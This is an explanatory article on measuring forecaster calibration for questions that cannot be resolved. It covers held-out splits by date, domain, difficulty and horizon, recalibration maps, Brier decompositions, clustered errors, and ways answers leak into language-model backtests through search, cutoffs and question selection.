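# Held-out question splits as stand-ins for questions that cannot be checked

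## Questions that can be checked and questions that cannot

Forecasters assign probabilities to statements whose truth nobody yet knows, and they learn how good their forecasts were when the answers become known. A question is *resolvable* if its answer becomes known and can be used to score a forecast. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% probability that US core inflation will be above 3% next month can be scored once the statistics office publishes the figure. A question is *unresolvable* if no answer is available for scoring, either for now or permanently. Whether the US economy would do worse under one party than under the other over the same four years is permanently unresolvable, because voters elect only one of them and nobody observes the economy under the other. Claims about the next century are unresolvable for now, and claims about what somebody privately intended may be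 permanently unresolvable.

A good record on resolvable questions is weaker evidence about unresolvable ones than it might seem, because people who build forecasting tests keep only the questions they can settle. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), for instance, a language model screens candidate statements under instructions to fail any that a third party could not decide without guessing. A claim that a treatment is "effective" fails unless it comes with a measurable criterion. The questions people most want advice on are often the kind such a screen removes.

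Forecasters also get no feedback on questions that cannot be checked. A forecaster who is overconfident about inflation learns of it within weeks and can adjust, but one who is overconfident about what would have happened under another government can stay that way for a whole career. Even on questions that can be checked, calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens, is uneven. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers who analysed about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms found that crowd forecasts generally matched event rates, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

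### Calibration and three scores

Suppose a forecaster gives probability pᵢ to question i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, meaning that P(y = 1 | p = q) = q for every probability q the forecaster uses. About seventy of every hundred events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% should happen.

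The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.25 either way. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, a continuously updated test of language-model forecasters, use this score and note that it is strictly proper, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected result. The algebra is short. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected cost of saying p is

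q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) comes from the unpredictability of the event, and no choice of p reduces it. The term (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score 0.09 on events with a 90% chance and 0.25 on coin flips.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch alone. The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, finds the absolute gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of yes answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the forecasts: ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |average p in b − share of yes in b|. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 events a 70% chance, of which 36 happen (60%), and 40 events a 20% chance, of which 8 happen (20%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

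*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen no case, with ties counting one half. If two events that happened got 0.9 and 0.4, and two that did not happen got 0.6 and 0.1, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. AUC depends only on the ordering, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged but makes calibrated forecasts miscalibrated. A forecaster who says 30% to every question, when 30% of them come true, has an ECE of 0, which means perfect calibration, but an AUC of 0.5, which means no ability to distinguish yes cases from no cases.

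### The formal problem

Let x be the information available to the forecaster (the question's wording, its subject and the evidence) and y the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an event question by a resolution criterion and a resolution date, and covers only predictions that outcomes can verify. That definition excludes unresolvable questions. To include them, let R = 1 if a question resolves and R = 0 if it does not. Every scored forecast is about a question drawn from P(x, y | R = 1), but anyone who relies on a forecast about an unresolvable question needs calibration under P(x, y | R = 0).

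The simplest bridge between the two distributions is an assumption that statisticians call *covariate shift*. Under it, the mix of questions may change, so that P(x | R = 1) and P(x | R = 0) differ, but the chance of each answer given the question's features stays the same:

P(y | x, R = 1) = P(y | x, R = 0).

Calibration can fail even when this holds. Imagine a forecaster who says 70% both to a set of political questions, of which 80% come true, and to a set of medical ones, of which 60% do. If the resolved questions are half political and half medical, the record shows 70% and looks perfect. If the unresolvable questions are all medical, the true rate there is 60%. Covariate shift does at least permit a repair, which is to weight each resolved question by w(x) = P(x | R = 0) / P(x | R = 1), that is, by how much more common its type is among the unresolvable ones. Then

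E[(p − y)² | R = 0] = E[w(x)(p − y)² | R = 1],

and the right-hand side contains only things an evaluator can observe. The repair needs every type of unresolvable question to turn up at least occasionally among the resolved ones. For questions about what would have happened otherwise, that condition seems hopeless from the start.

A worse difficulty is that nobody can test the covariate-shift assumption for unresolved questions. The data contain x for every question but y only where R = 1, so any values of P(y | x, R = 0) fit them equally well. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to 1,000 questions that look alike, 600 of them resolve, and 420 of those come out yes, exactly matching the forecast. Among the remaining 400, the number of true yes answers could be anything from 0 to 400, so the rate over all 1,000 lies somewhere between 42% and 82%. Collecting ten times as many questions, with the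 same share unresolved, would leave that range just as wide.

Ordinary cases give reason to doubt the assumption. One example is the question of whether a manufacturer knew about a defect in its product. A leak or a lawsuit may eventually prove that it knew, but if it didn't know, often nothing turns up and the question stays open. The resolved cases will then have a higher proportion of yes answers than the unresolved ones, even when the forecaster had the same information about both.

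### Hidden answers as a stand-in

Evaluators can hide the answers to questions that have already resolved and use those questions as stand-ins for unresolvable ones. The forecaster, or whoever tunes it, may use the answers to some of the resolved questions, the *source questions*. The evaluator hides the answers to another group, the *held-out questions*, until the final scoring, and deliberately picks that group to differ from the source questions in some way. The *degradation* is the loss of calibration or accuracy between the two groups. If the held-out questions differ from the source questions in much the same way that unresolved questions differ from resolved ones, the degradation gives some idea of what to expect on the *target questions*, the unresolvable ones about which the evaluator wants a conclusion. This inference depends mainly on that resemblance, which evaluators can test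 only in part.

There are four main ways to choose the held-out group:

- A split by date holds out the questions that come after some cutoff, so that the forecaster faces a period it has not seen.
- A split by domain holds out a whole subject, such as medicine, and leaves all the others for tuning.
- A split by difficulty leaves the easier questions for tuning and holds out the harder ones.
- A split by horizon leaves questions that resolve within days or weeks for tuning and holds out those that take months or years.

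Researchers on long-term risk already use something like a split by horizon. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts about dangers from artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 people, including domain experts and superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting. Most of the questions such a tournament is meant to address will stay unscored for a long time, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. This result is informative about the long-term forecasts only if skill over three years predicts skill over much longer periods, which the 38 questions cannot establish.

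Researchers also use two other substitutes for missing answers. For market questions that are still open, Karger and colleagues measure the squared distance between a forecast and the platform's latest crowd forecast, reasoning that crowds move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. This is sensible for a question with a resolution date, but without one it would reward agreement with a crowd whose accuracy is equally unknown. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute use the strategy game *Freeciv* for causal questions. They can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and watch what follows, which lets them answer questions that would be unresolvable in history. Applying the results to the world further assumes that performance drops by the same amount from ordinary to causal questions there as in the game,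 though Alexander sees no obvious reason why it should differ.

### Who wants probabilities for claims nobody can check

Officials choosing between policies want to know what each would cause, and funders of work on catastrophic risk want probabilities for events decades away. The most demanding use is probably in AI safety research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators propose to build a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want it to make probabilistic predictions about latent or unobserved variables as well as observable events. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a later design in which one use of the predictor is as a guardrail. It estimates how far a proposed action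 or answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and the surrounding software withholds the output if the estimate passes a threshold. When the guardrail blocks an action, nobody learns whether the harm would have followed, so its false alarms go unrecorded.

Bengio and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that as training continues their predictor comes arbitrarily close to the Bayesian posterior on nearly all deployment queries. The posterior is the probability that follows from a fixed prior and a fixed body of data. They extend the argument to claims that cannot be observed. It may be impossible to check whether a person had a certain intention, but "the posterior probability of that intention is below 5%" is a mathematical statement that is true or false given the data, and training can in principle push the predictor toward getting it right. At best, this makes the predictor agree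 with the posterior, which can itself be wrong if the prior is bad or the data are thin, as they acknowledge. Agreement with the posterior therefore does not guarantee calibration against the world. They also ask anyone who builds such a system to test the paper's premises about language empirically, including in subjects where the training data consist mostly of people's assertions and contain few established facts. A split by domain could provide part of such a test.

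### How language models compare with human forecasters

On resolvable questions, the best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. When Karger and colleagues ran the first round of ForecastBench in 2024, expert forecasters were clearly ahead of the top language model. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected parity in late 2026 if the trend held. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on questions taken from prediction markets and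 similar platforms. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

More recent results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, point the same way. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The margin had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

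Markets can pay out only on events that somebody can observe, so an unresolvable question ordinarily has no market price to start from. On ForecastBench, by contrast, both the superforecasters and the AI systems saw a market price for each market question before answering. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, calculates that copying this price would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. In August 2026, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack the tools and scaffolding of the leading entries, scored 68.1 when shown the price and 51.5 without it.

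There is little direct evidence on less traditional questions. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested language models on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a given party won an election. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted believed that AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions, and would not guess whether the systems had passed the average smart person. A new benchmark was some months away.

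## How a held-out split is built and scored

Evaluators usually test a forecaster on hidden answers with a random split. They shuffle the questions, set some aside and score the forecaster on those. This measures performance on more questions of the same kind, but to stand in for unresolvable questions, the held-out set needs questions deliberately chosen to differ in kind from the rest.

### From random splits to shifted ones

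*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) describes an early example from machine learning, a handwriting-recognition competition run by the US standards agency NIST. The training data came from Census workers and the official test data from high-school students. Systems with under 1% error on the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later made the MNIST benchmark by mixing both populations into the training and test sets, with no writer in both sets. The mixed test set no longer measured how well a system performed on a new population.

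Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared scores on random splits with scores on fresh samples from similar sources for seven language tasks. Scores were higher on the random splits in all seven. In one task, detecting whether somebody had swapped two neighbouring words, the system made 80% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split, but only 45% fewer on new samples. Adversarial splits, which make the test set as unlike the training set as possible, gave scores closest on average to those on new samples, but still overestimated them on four tasks.

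Søgaard and colleagues concluded that the covariate-shift assumption fails for language data. That conclusion seems too strong, because a split can only rearrange texts already in the collection, and new samples may contain kinds of text that the collection lacks. Reweighting would then fail even if the assumption held. Still, their results are a warning that even a deliberately hard split can understate the loss.

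Later work made the choice of split depend more on the intended use. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), a study of systems that divide words into meaningful parts, compared scores on test splits with scores on new samples. When the new samples were adversarial, scores on adversarial splits differed from scores on those samples by 0.09 on average, and scores on random splits by 0.15, on an accuracy measure running from 0 to 1. In *Splytters*, a software library with 31 ways of splitting data, Larson and Shah (2026) report accuracy drops of up to 36.1 points compared with random splits. One of their splits separated short sentences from long ones so cleanly that a classifier could tell the two sides apart with an AUC of 0.995, yet accuracy did not drop. A held-out group can look very different without being harder, which is one reason to use more than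 one split.

### The procedure

The same steps serve for splits by date, domain, difficulty and horizon:

1. Choose the splitting variable and the dividing line before seeing any scores. An evaluator who tries ten splits and reports the largest drop has partly measured luck. For a split by difficulty, the measure of difficulty should not come from the tested forecaster's own errors.
2. Leave a gap between the two groups. Drop questions from the months around the dividing date, questions that belong to both domains, or the middle band of difficulty or horizon.
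3. Fit everything on source questions, including prompts and the recalibration map. Keep some source questions out of the fitting, because a map looks too good on the answers that shaped it.
4. Freeze the whole system.
5. Forecast the held-out questions, then reveal the answers and score them once.
6. Report the degradation from the reserved source questions to the held-out ones, with an interval around it.

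Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, use a procedure close to this one. They studied language models acting as judges, which state the probability that another model's answer is correct. They fixed the questions, answers and prompts before fitting any map, then fitted maps in each of eight subject areas and tested each map in the other seven. With eight judges, this gave 448 transfers in the main experiment. Their results also show why the groups of answers must stay separate. The correlation between the difference in accuracy between two areas and how badly a map transferred was 0.25 when the two quantities were measured on different answers, and would have been 0.44 if some answers had been used for both.

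The gap between the earlier and later questions also needs to be chosen carefully. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved prediction-market questions and left a six-month gap, based on the earliest knowledge cutoff among four Claude models. The other three Claude models have listed cutoffs after the later group begins, so some of its questions may not be new to them.

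### Four places where an answer can get in

An evaluator can keep an answer out of one part of a forecasting system even when another part already contains it. This is easiest with the recalibration map, because whoever fits the map chooses which answers to use. Fitting it requires nothing from the model except its stated probabilities, so an outside evaluator can do it even when the model's inner workings are secret.

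Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, and evaluators control those examples only when they do the fine-tuning themselves. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an open-weight OpenAI model on 7,076 resolved news questions and used another 965 only for the final evaluation. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) took its test questions from five news outlets excluded from the fine-tuning data, so that habits picked up from particular outlets would not help. Neither precaution undoes fine-tuning by the original developer.

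Only the developer controls pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. An outsider can at best choose questions whose answers appeared afterwards. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, since models sometimes have information about later events. Pretraining also affects the other splits. For example, holding out medicine hides medical answers from the map, but the model may have been trained on those answers unless the questions also postdate pretraining.

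Finally, the person or program that writes the questions may know what happened. Paleka and colleagues describe a dataset of questions generated from old news reports. One asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask before it happened. Even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing their own questions before the events, but those who use an existing dataset have to trust its makers.

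### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.9 to many source questions and 80% of them come true. The recalibration map then changes 0.9 to 0.8. Temperature scaling, a common kind of map, divides the log-odds of every forecast by a constant T. In this example T is about 1.58, so 0.7 becomes 0.63. Platt scaling uses two constants, a and b, and replaces the log-odds L with aL + b.

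The evaluator freezes the map and turns to 100 held-out questions on which the forecaster also says 0.9. Of these, 65 come true. The map has changed the forecasts to 0.8, so the remaining gap is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. Without the map it would be 0.25. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or about 0.05, which gives a 95% interval for the remaining gap of roughly 0.06 to 0.24. (If the source rate of 80% also came from only 100 questions, the standard error of the degradation would be about 0.06.)

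The degradation is 0.15 either way, since the gap grows from 0 to 0.15 with the map and from 0.10 to 0.25 without it. But the map still helps. The *excess Brier score*, the part of the score that comes from miscalibration, is the square of the gap:

- with the map, 0.15² = 0.0225
- without the map, 0.25² = 0.0625

The map removed 64% of the excess on questions it was not fitted on. Squaring makes chance variation look like miscalibration, so these figures are slightly too high on average. A correction from *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) subtracts about 0.0023 from each.

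A map can also make forecasts worse. If 88 of the 100 held-out questions had come true, the original 0.9 would have been off by 0.02 and the corrected 0.8 by 0.08.

### How well maps carry over

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the classic study of calibration under shift. It tested image classifiers on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and calibration worsened as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images worked well for small shifts and much less well for large ones. On advertising data with some input values randomly replaced, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better under shift.

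Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models and found that calibration decayed more slowly under shift in some recent designs. The designs that were best calibrated on ordinary images also tended to be best calibrated on shifted ones. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the newest models they tested were underconfident on ordinary images. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, so moderate shift improved these models' calibration. But a map fitted on ordinary images also raises their confidence, to correct this underconfidence, and under heavy distortion it could leave them worse calibrated than no map.

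Results for other kinds of data vary widely. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a map fitted on clean text gave 63% of the improvement on text in capitals that a refitted map would have given. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images did not reduce the calibration error on cloudy ones, where the ECE was 0.400 before and 0.403 after.

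Afrin and Shihab's experiment is the closest to a split by domain. Platt maps fitted in one subject area and applied to another made the Brier score worse in 34% of transfers, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Each fit used only 24 questions, which probably hurt the Platt map more because it has two constants to fit. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new area did harm in only 9% of transfers, but no such answers are available for unresolvable questions. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration in the new area using only answers from the first area and unanswered questions from the new one, because the same data fit very different true rates.

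### Adjusting for base rates

In the worked example, the raw Brier score of the recalibrated forecasts rises from 0.16 on the source questions to 0.25 on the held-out ones. Miscalibration accounts for 0.0225 of that 0.09 rise. The other 0.0675 arises because events that happen 65% of the time are harder to predict than events that happen 80% of the time.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy's decomposition of 1973 separates such effects for a whole set of questions. Put the forecasts into groups, where group k has n_k forecasts of p_k and a share o_k of yes answers, and let o be the share of yes answers overall. Then

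Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The three terms are *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability is the excess Brier score again, and zero is best. Resolution is higher when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who gives every question the overall rate, which *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) calls a "base rate judge". Recalibration can improve reliability, but the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that it cannot improve resolution.

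A *skill score* expresses the improvement over a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score).

Suppose half the source questions resolve yes but only a tenth of the held-out ones do. A judge who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.25 on the source questions and 0.09 on the held-out ones. If a forecaster scores 0.20 and 0.085, their skill relative to that judge falls from 0.20 to about 0.06, even though their raw score looks much better.

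Li and colleagues' results show how easily raw scores can mislead. All six of their models had lower (better) Brier scores on the later questions than on the earlier ones, although memorising some of the earlier answers would tend to have the opposite effect. Two of the six, both Qwen models, have an October 2023 cutoff, which according to the paper comes before both groups of questions. Their scores improved by 0.030 and 0.021, about as much as those of the Claude models. The most likely explanation is that the later questions were easier to score well on.

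A forecaster's measured skill also depends on the reference it is compared with. Li and colleagues use the base rate of each group of questions, which nobody could have known in advance. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), a study of forecasts about cancer trials, uses the completion rate in the training data, 84.2%. A rate taken from source questions is a fairer comparison for a real forecaster, but it predicts poorly when the base rate shifts, which inflates the forecaster's measured skill.

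Pooling groups with different base rates can inflate a skill score. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where forecasters know each island's climate but nothing more about its weather. If it is warm on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, a forecaster who repeats these rates has a Brier score of 0.09. Always forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.64, although the skill on each island is zero. An evaluator who holds out several domains together therefore needs to calculate skill separately for each domain and then average the results.

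Wording can also distort skill scores because, as Merkle and Hartman note, base rates depend on how the answers are labelled. "Will the minister resign?" and "Will the minister stay?" are the same question with yes and no exchanged. Rewording half of the held-out questions in the earlier example this way would move their base rate from 10% to 50%. The forecaster's Brier score would stay at 0.085, but skill would rise from 0.06 to 0.66. Evaluators should fix a rule for wording before they start and use it in both groups. Even then, two sets with equal base rates can differ in how predictable their events are. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions avoids that problem, but shows only which of them has the worse score.

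### Questions that share a cause

The standard error of 0.05 in the worked example assumes 100 independent questions, but forecasting questions often depend on the same event. A pandemic affects questions about travel, school closures and oil prices, and a forecaster who misjudges the pandemic will probably get many of them wrong. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 US politics two years ahead. A forecaster could pick one presidential candidate and answer every question as if that candidate had won. Half the time this would give an excellent score from one lucky guess.

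If questions come in clusters of m, and errors within a cluster have correlation ρ, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that the 100 held-out questions concern ten elections, with ten questions on each, and ρ is 0.5. They are then worth about 18 independent questions. The standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and the interval for the remaining gap now runs from about −0.07 to 0.37. The evaluator can no longer be confident that the map failed at all.

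Nobody knows ρ, so evaluators use a *cluster bootstrap*. They draw ten elections at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. They include all the questions from each election drawn and recalculate the gap. They repeat the whole process a couple of thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Turtel and colleagues do something similar with repeated forecasts, keeping all five forecasts of a question together. This accounts for repeated forecasts of the same question, but not for different questions about the same event.

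Afrin and Shihab's 448 transfers came from just eight judges and eight subject areas. Because each judge and each area appears in many transfers, they resampled both as clusters. The correlation between accuracy differences and the effect of the map was 0.25, with a clustered interval from −0.09 to 0.55. That interval includes zero, although the evidence for a correlation had looked very strong in a simpler test (p of about 0.0005).

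The evaluator should also keep all the questions in a cluster, such as those about one election, on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the answer to a question in the source group may give away the answer to one in the held-out group. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* keeps all the trials in a drug programme together in one of its comparisons. The bootstrap also needs a fair number of clusters. If every held-out question depends on one election, resampling cannot show how the forecaster would have done in another, and more questions about the same election will not help.

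## Keeping answers out of a split by date

A split by date relies on the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data should contain nothing. If the training data end in March and a country votes in June, the model cannot have learned the result in training. An evaluator in December, who already knows the result, can ask about the election as if it had not happened yet and score the forecast at once. Researchers call this *backtesting*. It saves months of waiting, but it works only if no news from after March reaches the model some other way.

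In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) built Autocast, an early example for language models, from 6,707 questions in three forecasting tournaments. They split the questions at mid-2021 rather than at random, because later questions can give away the answers to earlier ones. For example, a training question about whether President Biden will pass a stimulus bill reveals the answer to a test question about whether Trump will win the 2020 election. They tested models on questions that resolved in the year after the split. They also supplied more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by publication date, so that a model forecasting on a given day could retrieve only articles already published. The best model got 65% of the true-or-false questions right, compared with 92% for the human crowd.

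About half of Autocast's questions had not resolved, and some concerned events decades away. Zou and colleagues left the unresolved questions out of the test set but allowed them in training, with the crowd's forecast in place of the missing answer. Splitting by date also changed the mix of topics. Social questions made up 12.6% of the training set and 28.2% of the test set, possibly because of Covid-19, so a drop in performance from training to test could partly come from the change of topic.

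Zou and colleagues warned that the split would not simulate forecasting for a model pretrained on text from after mid-2021. Practically every model now in use was pretrained on such text, so evaluators have to keep moving the dividing date forward. The answers to each new set of questions can leak in several ways.

### Questions that resolved early

The first leak comes from collecting questions because they have resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so somebody assembling a backtest in 2025 would find the question resolved and include it. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was "no". A forecaster that can tell it is in a 2025 backtest can work out the answer without any information about the Queen's health.

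Keeping only questions that have already resolved can have a large effect on measured calibration. Suppose that 100 questions ask in early 2024 whether various things will happen by the end of 2030. Each has a 40% chance, and half of the events that do happen come before the end of 2025. An evaluator who collects resolved questions at that point will find about 20, all with the answer yes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 40% each time gets a Brier score of 0.36 on them, compared with an expected score of 0.24 over all 100 questions. An overconfident forecaster who said 100% each time gets a perfect score. A recalibration map fitted on these resolved questions would push probabilities upward and make forecasts on other questions worse.

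Paleka and colleagues found this problem in published datasets. In one, at least 3.8% of the questions were about events that had resolved early, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. The first dataset included questions such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could resolve within the collection period only if the answer was yes.

Their remedy is to keep a question only if *every possible answer* could have been verified by the time of the evaluation. The evaluator decides this from the question's terms, without looking at what happened. The Sudan question fails until 2036, even if the war starts sooner. The question about the Queen failed in 2025 but passes now, because her hundredth birthday would have been in April 2026.

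The rule excludes most long-range questions, because their deadlines have not passed. It also does not correct for questions that were never written. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop covering it, and a program that generates questions from later news reports is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

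The manufacturer's defect example has the same kind of selection. A backtest can use deadlines to correct it, but questions about private knowledge have no date by which the answer would have come out, whichever it was.

### Searches that return later pages

Good forecasting needs recent evidence, so evaluators usually let a model search the web but restrict the results to pages from before the as-of date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such restrictions work. The researchers used Google's date filter to retrieve about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer. A third of the pages contained information from after the date in the filter. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%,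 at least one page gave the answer outright. The corresponding figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

They found four ways in which later information got through:

- Somebody had updated the page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- The article was old but the page around it was new. Beside a 2016 article, a list of related stories mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
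- The page gave a false date. One that claimed its last update was in 2020 described Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- Something was missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so there had probably been no war by 2024.

The leaks improved scores substantially. On 93 questions from 2025, an open-weight OpenAI model had a Brier score of 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages containing major clues or the answer. The last figure overstates the effect on an ordinary backtest, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, then showed the model only the leaking pages. Leaks were also less common for recent dates. Later information appeared in about 46% of Google's pages when the filter was set to 2021 or 2022, but in 27% when it was set to 2025, presumably because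 people had less time to update the pages.

Search engines can also leak later information through the order of their results, even when every page predates the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. Few people outside the field had reason to look for it then. Today's ranking software reflects what people have cared about since, and a filter that checks each page separately cannot detect this. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with simple word counts or older software, though they accept that this may make the search much worse.

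A frozen archive is the more thorough solution. In *FutureSim* (2026), models answer 330 questions about the first three months of 2026 and can read only a local folder of news articles. The software adds each day's articles as the simulated date advances. The archive has no sidebars showing later news, but it also lacks most of what a real forecaster could look up. For this reason, *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that keeps the live web and has a language model remove later content and anything that reveals the answer before the forecaster sees it.

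Such filters miss some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed a filter and found that 137 (1.37%) still stated a fact from after the cutoff. A model may read many results for one question. If it reads 50 and leaks occur independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9863⁵⁰, or about 50%. However, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and a leaked fact need not be the answer. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a second language model flagged at least one result as a leak for 14 of the 76 questions on which the forecaster had searched the web.

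Filtering can also make the backtest easier than the real task, even when nothing has leaked. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have suggested the wrong answer before somebody corrected it. The filter then discards the corrected version, and the forecaster never sees the misleading one that a person at the time would have read.

These problems make gains from search hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combined an offline archive with screened live search and found that retrieval improved the Brier scores of all eight models tested. El Lahib and colleagues, however, found no benefit from leak-free pages. Stronger models and better research may explain the difference, but leaks that got past the screen would also improve the scores.

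### Cutoffs that are not exact

Even without search, a model may have learned about events after its stated cutoff. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, not as a guarantee for forecasting tests. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Biden had met Xi that year. It replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they added an instruction saying its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not confirm a leak, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit and the model may have guessed.

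One model can have several cutoffs. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, the pretraining data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra run to September 2025, but the data for its later training run to May 2026. An evaluator who relied on the first date could ask about eight months of events that the model might have seen. The review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Facts from after the cutoff can also reach a model through the standing instructions that a company attaches to every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

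Researchers can estimate a cutoff by asking about events month by month and finding where accuracy falls. *LLMLagBench* (2025) puts this point at September 2023 for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, although OpenAI's declared cutoff is mid-2024. The model's own answer was September 2021. These estimates show where a model's knowledge becomes thin, but a forecasting test needs the point where it stops. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests financial knowledge, estimates a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also describes the model's knowledge as reliable up to that month, but the training data extend to July. Events from the five months in between are therefore unsafe for a backtest, even though the model answers questions about them poorly.

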